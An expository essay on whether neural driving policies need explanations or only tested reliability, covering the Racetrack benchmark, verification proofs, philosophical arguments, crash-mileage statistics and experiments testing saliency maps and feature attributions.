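The same researchers built TraceVis, a 3D visualisation program, to fill these gaps. It uses simulated runs from every combination of starting position and velocity. Perspicuous Computing's *TraceVis* describes how an engineer selects a starting point on the map and sees the paths the car took from there, grouped by where they ended. Bars along the walls show how often the car crashed at each spot, and another view adds time as a third dimension to distinguish slow routes to the goal from fast ones.

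In an example with invented numbers, a heat map might show an engineer that 30% of runs from a certain cell end in a crash. TraceVis might show her that nearly all of those crashes happen in the same two cells on the outside of the next bend, and that every run that crashed there entered the bend at speed 4. That is much closer to an ordinary explanation of a crash, although it still only describes what the car did. Only user studies can show whether engineers draw the right conclusions from such pictures.

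### Proofs for a program that calls a network

DSMC can show that crashes are rare, but it can't prove them impossible, however many runs it simulates. In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021) tried to prove that crashes cannot happen. They analysed the network together with the program that calls it. In their version of Racetrack, that program is a controller of about 400 lines of C code, which keeps track of the car, calls the network for an acceleration and works out the consequences. A crash can result from a fault in the controller, a fault in the network or the way the two interact.

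Their method, abstract interpretation, runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. The analysis of the controller might establish that the car is between cells 10 and 12 at speed 1 or 2 when the program calls the network. A second analysis then works out every acceleration the network could choose for these inputs. The first analysis uses that set to compute all the positions and speeds that could result, then calls the second analysis again for the next step. If no set within 50 steps contains a crash, the car can't crash in that time, whichever accelerations fail.

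The sets may be too large but never too small. For example, if the network can only choose actions 1 and 7 but the analysis can only store ranges, the analysis has to record "1 to 7" and consider five actions that never occur, one of which might lead into a wall. A failed proof is therefore no evidence that the car is unsafe. Christakis and colleagues needed a more precise way of storing sets before their proofs succeeded.

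The results below are for well-trained networks. The numbers of free cells come from counting them on the published maps.

| Map | Free cells | Cells from which the car provably reaches the goal | Share | Average time per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-small | 233 | 216 | 93% | 15 min |
| Barto-big | 549 | 455 | 83% | 19 min |
| Ring | 695 | 499 | 72% | 12 min |

When Christakis and colleagues analysed the controller alone and assumed the network could return any output, they could not prove safety for a single cell. Less well-trained networks also led to fewer proofs, with an unexpected exception on Barto-big, where a poor network provably avoided crashes from more cells than a mediocre one. The researchers suspect the poor network had learned to avoid walls before it learned to make progress.

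A car can provably reach the goal from 83% of Barto-big, yet DSMC gave crash probabilities above 0.5 on large parts of the same map. The networks were different, but the noise probably matters more. In the runs behind the table, accelerations never failed within three cells of an obstacle. Fewer proofs succeeded when failures were allowed closer to the walls, and Christakis and colleagues did not attempt the case where failures can happen anywhere because they expected no cell to be provably safe. A proof has to hold for every possible sequence of failures, however unlikely. The braking car could not be proved safe at six cells or at seven, even though its risk is half as large at seven, so the probability is more useful on a slippery road.

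Christakis and colleagues showed the advantage of including the controller by giving it a safety function. Before each move, the controller simulated up to three further steps and reversed the network's acceleration if the simulation predicted a crash. With a mediocre network on Barto-small, this made some additional cells provably safe, but analysing a cell took nearly four times as long, and a few proofs that worked with one step of lookahead failed with three. Unlike CW-Net's concepts, these proofs cover both the network and the code that overrides it.

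*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* uses another method for proofs of this kind. It simplifies the set of states that a policy can reach and checks whether any are unsafe. After a feasibility study on Racetrack, the paper concludes that such verification may be more feasible than it first appears.

### Whether this explains why

The obvious objection is that all these methods establish what a policy does but not why. Gros and colleagues themselves describe the networks as functions that "merely need to be called not analyzed".

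Racetrack illustrates the objection because the network receives both the car's coordinates and its distance from the walls. One network might brake before a bend because a wall is near. Another might have learned to brake at cell (12, 20), wherever the walls are. On the map they trained on, the two could behave identically and have identical heat maps. If someone moved the wall, the first would adapt and the second would drive into it, and the engineer could not have predicted this difference from the original measurements.

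Defenders of measurement can fairly say that behaviour is a legitimate thing to explain. Bohlender and Köhl's definition allows the aspect X to be a system's behaviour under certain conditions, and a heat map may well make an engineer understand that behaviour, but the safety driver at the cone had a different question.

A better reply is that the measurements answer one kind of "why" question, which is whether a crash happened because the driver made a mistake or because the road was too slippery for anyone. Baier and colleagues write that TraceVis can help find the crashes for which "the dominating reason is a bad policy decision" rather than noise in the scenario. Let m(s) be the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve from state s, and let q(s) be the network's own crash probability from s. Then m(s) is the unavoidable risk and q(s) − m(s) is the risk the network adds.

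The same idea applies to a single crash. Suppose the car is moving at speed 3 with the wall seven cells ahead, again with no room to steer. Braking at every step is the best policy here, so the unavoidable risk is 0.136. The network keeps the car's speed unchanged for one step, which brings the car to four cells from the wall and raises the lowest achievable risk to 0.488. Then it brakes, but the braking fails, leaving the car one cell from the wall at speed 3 and certain to crash.

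| Event | Lowest achievable risk afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Start, wall seven cells ahead | 0.136 | |
| The network keeps its speed | 0.488 | 0.352 |
| Braking fails | 1 | 0.512 |

An investigator can conclude that the network's decision more than tripled the risk, and that the rest was bad luck. This is a contrastive explanation because it compares what the network did with what the best policy would have done. It is true of the network by construction, because the network did keep its speed. The attributions and concept values described earlier would not provide this explanation.

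This count needs careful interpretation. The failed braking contributes more than the decision, but it was fatal only because the network had already wasted a step. The result also depends on where the count starts. If it starts seven cells from the wall, a risk of 0.136 counts as unavoidable, but a better policy might never have approached the wall at speed 3. The count should therefore begin at the start of the drive. It also requires the lowest achievable risk at every step, which is feasible to calculate for a map of moderate size but not for a street.

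The Ring experiment provides another kind of explanation by tracing a fault to the network's training. The network failed at the top of the map because its training had never rewarded driving there. When Gros and colleagues changed where the episodes started, the fault disappeared. This is good evidence of the cause because they intervened on the training rather than only inferring the cause from its history. They had no comparable explanation for the network that got worse near the start of Barto-big after 70,000 episodes, although their measurements showed where to train it again.

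Neither answer shows what a network reacts to when it brakes. To distinguish the network that responds to walls from the one that has memorised coordinates, an engineer would have to move a wall and measure again. DSMC makes the second measurement easy and gives it a stated error. But the engineer has to think of moving the wall, and she has no reason to if both networks look perfect on the heat map.

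## The case that tested reliability is enough without explanation

Sceptics about explanation would accept measurements like those on Racetrack, if someone could make them for real cars. They think that if enough testing shows a car is safer than the drivers it replaces, it should be allowed on the road before anyone can explain its decisions, because more people would die during the wait. The philosophers who developed this argument mostly had medicine, loans and policing in mind, and it doesn't always fit driving well.

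### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London argues from medicine, and Buijsman (2023) quotes his main examples in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to prescribe both, because patients got better. But relying on theory has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that where people know little about the underlying causes, preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one harms patients. A company that chose a readable planner over an opaque one with fewer crashes would be making the same mistake.

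Buijsman objects that a network that makes decisions is more like the doctor than the drug. Aspirin doesn't make decisions, but a doctor does, and she can explain why she prescribed it. But her reason may simply be that aspirin helped similar patients, and a manufacturer can give the same sort of reason for putting a planner on the road.

The analogy between drugs and driving networks has other weaknesses. Drug trials assign patients to treatments at random, so the groups tend to be similar in other respects. Robotaxis and human drivers use different streets at different hours and in different weather, and researchers have to correct for that afterwards. Aspirin is also the same compound it was decades ago, while a driving network can change with every update.

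### Which decisions need a reason

A good record does not justify every decision. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines that the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge in a patient. A nurse who asks why will not be satisfied to hear how good the surgeon is. Robbins still opposes a general rule that AI must be explainable, because he thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. For example, his daughter owes an explanation when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. Nor does a network's decision to flag a card payment as suspicious need an explanation, since the customer can confirm the payment and the bank only cares whether the network outperforms other methods.

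Robbins requires an explanation for any decision that can cause harm, and he thinks machine learning should not make such decisions at all. Braking hard in front of other traffic can cause harm, so by his rule a neural network should not plan a car's path.

Robbins supports the rule with a catch-22. An explanation is useful only if someone can tell whether the reasons in it are acceptable, but anyone who knows the acceptable reasons could write them into an ordinary program, which would make machine learning unnecessary. Buijsman answers that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write down rules that produce good decisions. Driving is one of his examples. We can tell whether someone drives well, and for appropriate reasons, but we struggle to describe fully how we do it ourselves, so the catch-22 fails for driving. Robbins's other point still holds. The need for an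 explanation depends on how much harm a decision can do, and a planner's decisions can do a lot.

### Other means to the same ends

Krishnan doubts that "explainability" is worth defining. She argues that other methods can serve most of the purposes people want explanations for. The table shows how these methods apply to driving, along with Buijsman's doubts about each.

| Purpose | Krishnan's substitute | Example in driving | Buijsman's doubt |
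|---|---|---|---|
| Justify trust in the output | A record of reliability | Crash rates | A good record does not reveal which individual decisions are bad |
| Prevent discrimination | Comparing outcomes between groups and checking the training data | How often the car brakes in time for adults, children and wheelchair users | These checks may not find every problem in practice |
| Settle disagreements between sources | Finding out which features each source uses | Whether the planner and the backup system rely on the same sensor | Two sources can use the same features and still disagree |

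Testing works well here as a substitute for explanation when checking for discrimination, because a tester can measure braking distances for wheelchair users without examining the network's internals. If the planner relies on cameras and the backup on radar, and both call for braking, their agreement is good evidence of an obstacle. Disagreements between them are harder to resolve. If both use the same estimate of a cyclist's position and only the backup brakes, knowing which features they used doesn't help anyone decide which was right. A sceptic could still collect many such cases and count which system was right more often.

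Krishnan allows for exceptions. Scientists may need to understand a model they use to find causes, and the public may refuse to accept opaque systems even where trusting them would be justified.

Durán and Jongsma, whose argument Buijsman also reviews, go further and question whether explanations could ever justify trust. A heat map comes from a program, so we need a reason to trust that program, then a reason to trust whatever we used to check it, and so on. Buijsman replies that we can check some explanations, such as counterfactuals, by running the network itself, without relying on another program.

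### The standard for human drivers

Human drivers can't explain themselves very well either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque, and worry that people hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. A driver who brakes and then says "I thought he was pulling out" may be sincere but wrong about what made her brake.

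Hill restates and rejects this argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency. Someone can accept the first premise and reject the second, because there may be reasons to expect more of machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations in *Algorithmic and human decision making*.

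Driving provides two such reasons. Examiners can pass a learner after a short test because they already know a lot about people, for example that someone who stops for a cyclist in a blue coat will also stop for one in a red coat. They can't assume this of a network. A fault in a network also affects every car that runs it, whereas a driver's bad habit affects only one car. Both are reasons to test networks much more thoroughly than people, but neither is enough to show that anyone also has to explain them.

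Zerilli and colleagues still want explanations, but of the kind we accept from people. These take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance", which treats behaviour as the result of beliefs and goals. For the taxi, such an explanation might be "it expected the cyclist to pull out", which satisfied the passenger but not the engineer.

### How many miles are enough

All these arguments assume that the car's reliability is known. Establishing its rate of deaths per mile takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. According to the summary in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they started from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and used the binomial distribution.

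Let p be the probability of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a car is safer than human drivers, the record must be so long that a car with the human rate would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / p.

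To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A car twice as safe as human drivers would often fail this test, because it would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance and have only a 22% chance of causing none. The same standard requires about 435 million miles in total after one death and about 580 million after two. Estimates of the distance needed to show an improvement of a particular size are larger still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites 5 billion miles from RAND for a 20% improvement and 5 billion from Volvo for 50%. It criticises the models behind these estimates for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there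 are few crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

Driverless Future counts fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people for reasons that have nothing to do with the driver. Using the 32,166 fatal crashes instead of the 35,091 deaths makes human drivers look slightly better, which raises the required test distance to about 290 million miles. At 50% confidence, 67 million miles would be enough, but a car no better than a human driver would then pass half the time.

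Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before cars go on sale. This is a problem for the sceptics, who wanted the driving record to replace explanation, but they have two ways around it.

One way to reduce the test miles needed is to count events more common than deaths. In 2013 there were about 77 injuries per 100 million miles on US roads, and the same formula requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles. But a low injury rate is evidence of a low death rate only if the two fall together. A car that never bumps into anything in city traffic could still have a rare fault that causes fatal crashes at high speed.

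The other is to count what engineers knew before the driving began. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant describes calculating how much driving adds to earlier confidence, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions first. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their car is ten times as safe as human drivers, but think there is a 10% chance that it is twice as deadly. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability that it is twice as deadly falls to about 1.4%. That is a useful result from much less driving, but it depends on the initial 90%, which the engineers need grounds for. Some of those grounds may come from knowing how the planner works, so explanation could still be evidence for reliability.

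### What driverless fleets have shown

Driverless cars have driven enough miles to compare their rates of common crashes with those of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

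These differences are too large to dismiss, even though the researchers work for Waymo. The human figures depend on police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the comparison is more reliable for serious injuries. The human group also includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars. That makes it the right group for measuring the effect of replacing average driving, but a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The distance driven is still too short to compare death rates. Even zero deaths in 56.7 million miles would give only 46% confidence that the death rate is below the human one.

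### New software, rare situations and other cities

The mileage calculation assumes that nothing relevant changes, but software changes often. Strictly, a company that updates its planner every month would have to restart the count each time. More training can make a policy better on average but worse in one place, as happened on Barto-big. Sceptics answer that engineers can replay recorded scenes with the new version, run it in simulation and release it to a few cars first. They can add that an update may also invalidate old explanations.

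So the dispute is about how much of the old version's record still applies to a new one. An engineer who could show that an update changed only how the planner treats parked lorries would have a good case for still counting most of that record. But she would need evidence for that claim about how the network works.

An average can also hide danger in rare situations. Suppose a car drives one mile in a thousand past roadworks at night, where it is 50 times as deadly as the average human driver is overall, and that it is half as deadly as that average everywhere else. Its overall death rate would still be 45% below the human one. In the same mailing-list discussion, Phil Koopman (2025) argues that public acceptance depends on such risk hot-spots as well as on the net rate. He also mentions negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another.

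Sceptics can answer that testers should report results for each situation separately. That is good advice, but following it requires far more data. To show from ordinary driving that the death rate at night-time roadworks is below the human average, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles through them, or 275 billion miles in total if they make up one mile in a thousand. Staged tests and simulation are quicker, but they cover only situations that someone has thought of.

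In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) describes how Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, causing cars to slow down in the middle of the highway. He argues that such errors are hard to anticipate because nobody understands the system well enough. But he admits that this one was easy to diagnose from the outputs, since the moon has the shape and colour of the light. Once the fault was visible, explanation was not needed to find its cause, though it is unclear whether explanation would have revealed the fault earlier.

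A record from one city raises a similar problem, since a planner that has learned the wide streets of Phoenix may not cope with snow in Boston. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it undermines their use in new settings. For medicine, London proposes restricting a system to the uses for which people have tested it, as regulators do with drugs. A robotaxi company can do the same by opening one city at a time, with safety drivers at first, and software can flag scenes unlike those in the training data. Buijsman objects in his earlier paper that such a warning doesn't show whether the network will handle an unusual scene sensibly or make a gross mistake. A cautious company would treat both cases as dangerous, which is safe but leads to more unnecessary stops.

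In his newer paper, Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter and argues that opaque systems often produce worse outcomes than their accuracy suggests, because people supervise them badly and can't easily correct their mistakes. Both points apply to a car with a safety driver, but the one about supervision applies much less to a car that drives with nobody on board. He concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, there is no objection to it on grounds of outcomes. Other objections would remain, such as that people should be able to challenge decisions that affect them.

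For the engineer, the disagreement is about whether explanations reveal dangerous faults that feasible testing would miss. They can do so only if they correctly identify what the network responds to. A false explanation could be worse than none, because it might persuade her to stop testing too soon.

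## Tests of explanations in small worlds where the truth is known

In a small world, researchers can measure how often an explanation correctly identifies what a network responds to. Removing the traffic cone in front of Motional's car was a single intervention, whereas in a grid world an experimenter can make thousands and sometimes try every possible case.

### From an explanation to an error rate

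The test has four steps:

1. **Turn the explanation into a prediction.** "It braked because the wall was near" becomes "it brakes if the wall is at most six cells ahead, and otherwise keeps its speed". If the explanation doesn't supply the number, the tester has to choose one, because otherwise no result could count against it.
2. **Intervene.** The tester changes the thing that the explanation names, and writes down the predicted action before running the network.
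3. **Compare.** The network's action either matches the prediction or it doesn't.
4. **Repeat.** The tester draws more cases from a stated set until the share of wrong predictions is known precisely enough.

The last step can use the same statistics as DSMC. By the Okamoto bound, 738 random cases are enough to estimate the error to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. In Racetrack, each case takes one call to the network and no simulated driving, because the network always returns the same action for the same state and failed accelerations only affect where the car goes next.

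### Moving the wall

This procedure can distinguish a network that responds to walls from one that has memorised places. In this invented example, a car drives along a straight corridor at speed 3 towards a wall in cell 20. The wall-based network brakes when the wall is at most six cells ahead, and the place-based network brakes from cell 14 onwards. On this map both networks brake in the same cells, so "it braked because the wall was near" fits every stop by either network.

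| Wall in cell | Car in cell | Cells to the wall | Prediction | Wall-based network | Place-based network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 9 | keep speed | keeps speed | keeps speed |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | brake | brakes | brakes |
| 23 | 14 | 9 | keep speed | keeps speed | brakes |
| 17 | 11 | 6 | brake | brakes | keeps speed |

The explanation is true of the first network and false of the second, but only the rows with a moved wall show the difference. In the last row, the place-based network carries on to cell 14, where it is three cells from the wall at speed 3 and can no longer avoid a crash.

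Suppose the tester tries every wall position from 17 to 23 with the car in every cell from 8 to 16, which makes 63 cases. For the place-based network, the explanation predicts the wrong action in 12 of them (19%). Although false, it still predicts 81% of the actions correctly, because most changes to the wall make no difference to what the car should do. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without a rival explanation to compare it with. The rival "It brakes from cell 14 onwards" makes no errors on the place-based network and 12 on the wall-based one.

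The tester can also shift the whole map, walls and car together, by a few cells. This changes the car's coordinates but not its distances from the walls, so the place-based network should change its action and the wall-based one should not. A network that uses both coordinates and distances would respond in both tests.

### Altered inputs that could not occur

The objection that impossible inputs reveal little about a network applies to this test as well as to attributions. If a tester changes only one of the Racetrack network's eight wall distances, the other seven may still describe the old wall, and no map could produce that combination. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, raise this objection against heat maps of game-playing networks, many of which are made by blurring or masking part of the picture, which produces images the game could never show.

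Atrey and colleagues solve this by changing the state of the game and having the game render the new image. The equivalent in Racetrack is to edit the map and have the simulator recompute all eight distances. This guarantees a possible input, but the tester still has to check that the edit changed nothing else that matters. For example, moving a wall might open a shorter route to the goal, and the network might keep its speed for that reason. They call edits with such side effects "fat-hand" interventions.

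Editing the map does not fully answer the objection, because a map can be possible but still unfamiliar to the network. A network that has driven on only one map has never been in cell 14 with the wall nine cells ahead, and its training did not favor any particular behavior there. There may be no clear answer to whether it used the wall or its position on the old map. But the engineer can still get a clear answer to her practical question of what the car will do when the road changes.

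Training on many maps would remove most of the difficulty, because wall distance and position would then vary separately. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) extends Racetrack with other traffic and with policies that generalise across maps, so suitable networks exist.

### What the Racetrack studies have tested

The published Racetrack studies measure policies but not explanation methods. This is surprising, since Baier and colleagues advocate using the benchmark to study explainability. Perspicuous Computing's project overview, *Research on Perspicuous Automated Decisions*, lists comparisons of how networks behave, how well they learn and how well verification techniques work on them. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) likewise treats DSMC as a way to verify a policy.

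The visualisation programs are closer to explanation. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, by Groß, Klauck and colleagues, describes a program meant to help experts decide whether to trust a policy. In a companion paper on the version of Racetrack with traffic, Gros, Groß and colleagues (2025) count critical states, in which a crash will follow within a given number of steps unless someone changes speed or direction. These programs show what policies did and where they nearly failed. Their published descriptions mention no test of whether an explanation of a decision is true.

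The Ring experiment, in which new starting points for the training episodes fixed the network's failure, is a partial exception. It properly tested an explanation, but the researchers had thought of that explanation themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable any method of producing explanations is. The evidence on methods comes from image classifiers, video games and a legal rule.

### Heat maps put to the test

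The simplest case with a known truth is a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. At each stage they computed heat maps by several methods and compared them with those from the trained network. A heat map that depends on what the network learned should stop resembling the original.

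The plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the score, passed this test. So did GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative contributions on the way back through the network, failed because it produced nearly the same picture throughout. Its combination with GradCAM also failed.

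In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained smaller networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in a handwritten zero. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, a standard image filter that outlines objects without using any network. A method of this kind could outline a cyclist even for a planner that ignores cyclists, and the outline would look like a good explanation for braking.

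Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one. After several stages of randomisation, people could still make out the bird in the explanation it produced. But the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the decision had become unrelated to the original explanation almost at once, a change that someone judging by eye would have missed.

Later work kept the test but qualified the verdict on particular methods. *Sanity Checks* used ordinary photographs and digits, where the object is often the only thing worth highlighting for any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and passed, so its earlier failure depended partly on the choice of pictures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency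 Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both randomisation tests to networks that locate objects, a task closer to a car's perception.

Researchers sometimes conclude too much when an explanation method passes a test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heat maps change greatly when the model's weights are random, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test supports only the conclusion that the heat maps depend on the weights, and heat maps that do so could still highlight the wrong things.

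Atrey and colleagues tested the explanations that people draw from heat maps. They reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used heat maps to support a total of 46 claims about game-playing networks. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the network's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. Some were unfalsifiable, such as the claim that a network had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

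One popular claim was that a network playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, had learned to aim the ball through gaps in the bricks, called "tunnels". Heat maps suggested this because they lit up around the gaps. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim with a version of the game that let them move the bricks sideways. If the network responded to tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the gap. Instead it grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, so it depended heavily on location, the same confusion as between walls and places.

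In Amidar, a game in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies, the heat maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers changed the score in four ways, for example by fixing it or resetting it to zero at intervals, and ran each version 50 times. The network played worse, often because it died early, although the displayed number should make no difference to good play. The heat maps had therefore correctly highlighted something that affected the network's play. But they looked much the same whether the change did a lot of damage or a little, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.27, so they did not show how the network used the score.

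A third claim was that the network monitors nearby enemies. Moving enemies closer or further away barely changed how strongly the heat maps highlighted them, and 1,000 frames of ordinary play would already have cast doubt on the claim.

In the Breakout and enemy tests, the researchers measured how the heat map changed, not what the network did. A full test of the tunnel claim would also record whether the paddle sent the ball towards the new gap. The results count against heat maps as evidence for the claims, but the network may still have aimed at some tunnels. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to find hypotheses and then testing those by experiment, which is easy for an engineer with a simulator.

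### High accuracy without the rule

An explanation can also go wrong by attributing to the network the rule it should have learned. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, showed how easily this can happen, using a rule they knew completely. Under Dutch tort law, someone has to pay for damage if five conditions hold, including that the act was unlawful and can be imputed to them. Steging and colleagues reduced the law to ten yes-or-no facts, giving 1,024 possible cases, and trained small networks to decide them.

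Networks trained on examples covering about a third of the cases were 98% to 99% accurate on a general test. To see whether they had learned imputability, the condition that the act can be imputed to the person, the researchers used the 128 cases in which all the other conditions hold. Someone must pay in 112 of these, and nobody has to in the other 16, solely because the act can't be imputed to the person. The paper reports that the networks got 87.5% of those 16 cases wrong, but its accuracy figure for the same type of network, 91.45% on the 128 cases, implies about 11 of the 16, or roughly two thirds. Either way, the networks had mostly ignored the condition.

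A network that ignored imputability entirely would still score about 99.1% on the general test. It would be wrong only in those 16 cases, because in every other case where imputability fails, another condition fails too. The general test drew half of its cases from the 912 in which nobody has to pay, so the 16 made up less than 1% of it.

Steging and colleagues therefore propose checking accuracy first, then using expert knowledge to design test sets in which only one condition varies. The corridor with the moved wall is such a test set for driving. They also tried a remedy, training networks on cases that failed one condition at a time of an invented rule for welfare benefits. These networks learned the conditions better, though still not perfectly, and lost little accuracy.

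Engineers can design such tests only for the conditions they think of, because nobody can write down the full rule for good driving. Still, the result is a reason for caution about text explanations in particular. A lawyer asked why the tort network found that nobody had to pay would cite the missing condition. That reason would fit the output in most cases, whether or not the network had used the condition. The reasons that a driving model learns from human annotators could be wrong in the same way.

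### What an attribution cannot settle

The two toy networks with the same Shapley values but different braking rules illustrate a general result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove it in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the network's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, in a model that only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the widely used version of Shapley values, have both properties.

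One input is enough to show the problem. The figures below are invented braking margins, and the baseline is a wall 15 cells away.

| Wall distance | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (now) | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 15 (baseline) | −4 | −4 |

Any complete method gives the wall distance an attribution of 5 − (−4) = 9 in both networks. If the wall were two cells further away, the output for braking would fall in Network C and rise in Network D. The attribution can't distinguish the networks because it compares the current input with a distant baseline, while the engineer is asking about a small change.

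The theorem generalises this. Suppose an engineer uses attributions to decide whether a network has some particular response to a small change in an input. Let sensitivity be her chance of detecting the response when it is there, and specificity her chance of correctly finding none when it isn't, each for the least favourable network. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and the theorem rules out anything better. The proof works because a flexible network can combine any behaviour near the current input with any attribution, as long as its outputs further away compensate.

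This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The theorem doesn't apply to very simple models, and attributions are reliable for linear ones.

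Changing the input and running the network again works better. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of input, then n random changes of up to δ will detect a response larger than ε with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

and will never report one that isn't there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give a 92% chance for a single input. The number grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and for ten inputs Bilodeau and colleagues calculate about 20,000. That is cheap for a Racetrack network. For the thousands of pixels in a camera image it is hopeless, so testers have to change whole objects, such as a wall or a cyclist.

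*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, as position and wall distance are on a fixed map. It proposes giving one score to a group of inputs. On a Racetrack map, that would produce a true statement about "position and wall distance", but the engineer would not learn which of them the network uses.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the corridor, training the same design twice might produce the wall-based network once and the place-based network the other time. A faithful ranking would put wall distance first for one and position first for the other, so it would not be stable. A ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of them, unless it left the two inputs tied and so was incomplete. Moving the wall avoids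 this problem because it tests the particular network that will drive the car.

### Explaining a measured behaviour

Most of these tests concern one decision at a time, but an engineer or investigator often wants to explain a habit. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, March 2026) proposes making such habits the target of explanation. One of its examples is a robotaxi fleet that brakes unnecessarily hard near cyclists. It defines a behaviour measure as any function m that assigns a number to a policy π, with higher values meaning the policy shows the behaviour more strongly.

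For tailgating, m(π) is the average of 1 − π(slow down | o) over a fixed set of observations o in which the car is close behind another, where π(slow down | o) is the probability that the policy slows down given o. If a policy slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such scenes, its tailgating score is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4. Unlike DSMC, this calculation needs no simulated drives, because it depends only on the policy's action probabilities in those scenes, not on what happens next.

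A measure can also be contrastive. The moved-wall test becomes

m(π) = π(brake | wall six cells ahead) − π(brake | wall nine cells ahead),

with the car in cell 14 both times. It is 1 for the wall-based network and 0 for the place-based one. Putting the question this way lets researchers give several explanation methods the same target and compare them, which is difficult when each method explains something slightly different.

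To support such comparisons, Rachum and colleagues built HighJax, a fast version of an existing highway simulator. The car drives on a four-lane road with fifty other vehicles ahead, and the policy chooses between moving left, moving right, speeding up, slowing down and doing nothing. It receives the positions and speeds of its own car and the four nearest vehicles ahead. Training rewards speed and keeping to the right, and penalises collisions. In one run, the policy first learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and the share of drives without a crash rose from 4% to 85% over the first four million time steps. Then it learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for the extra collisions.

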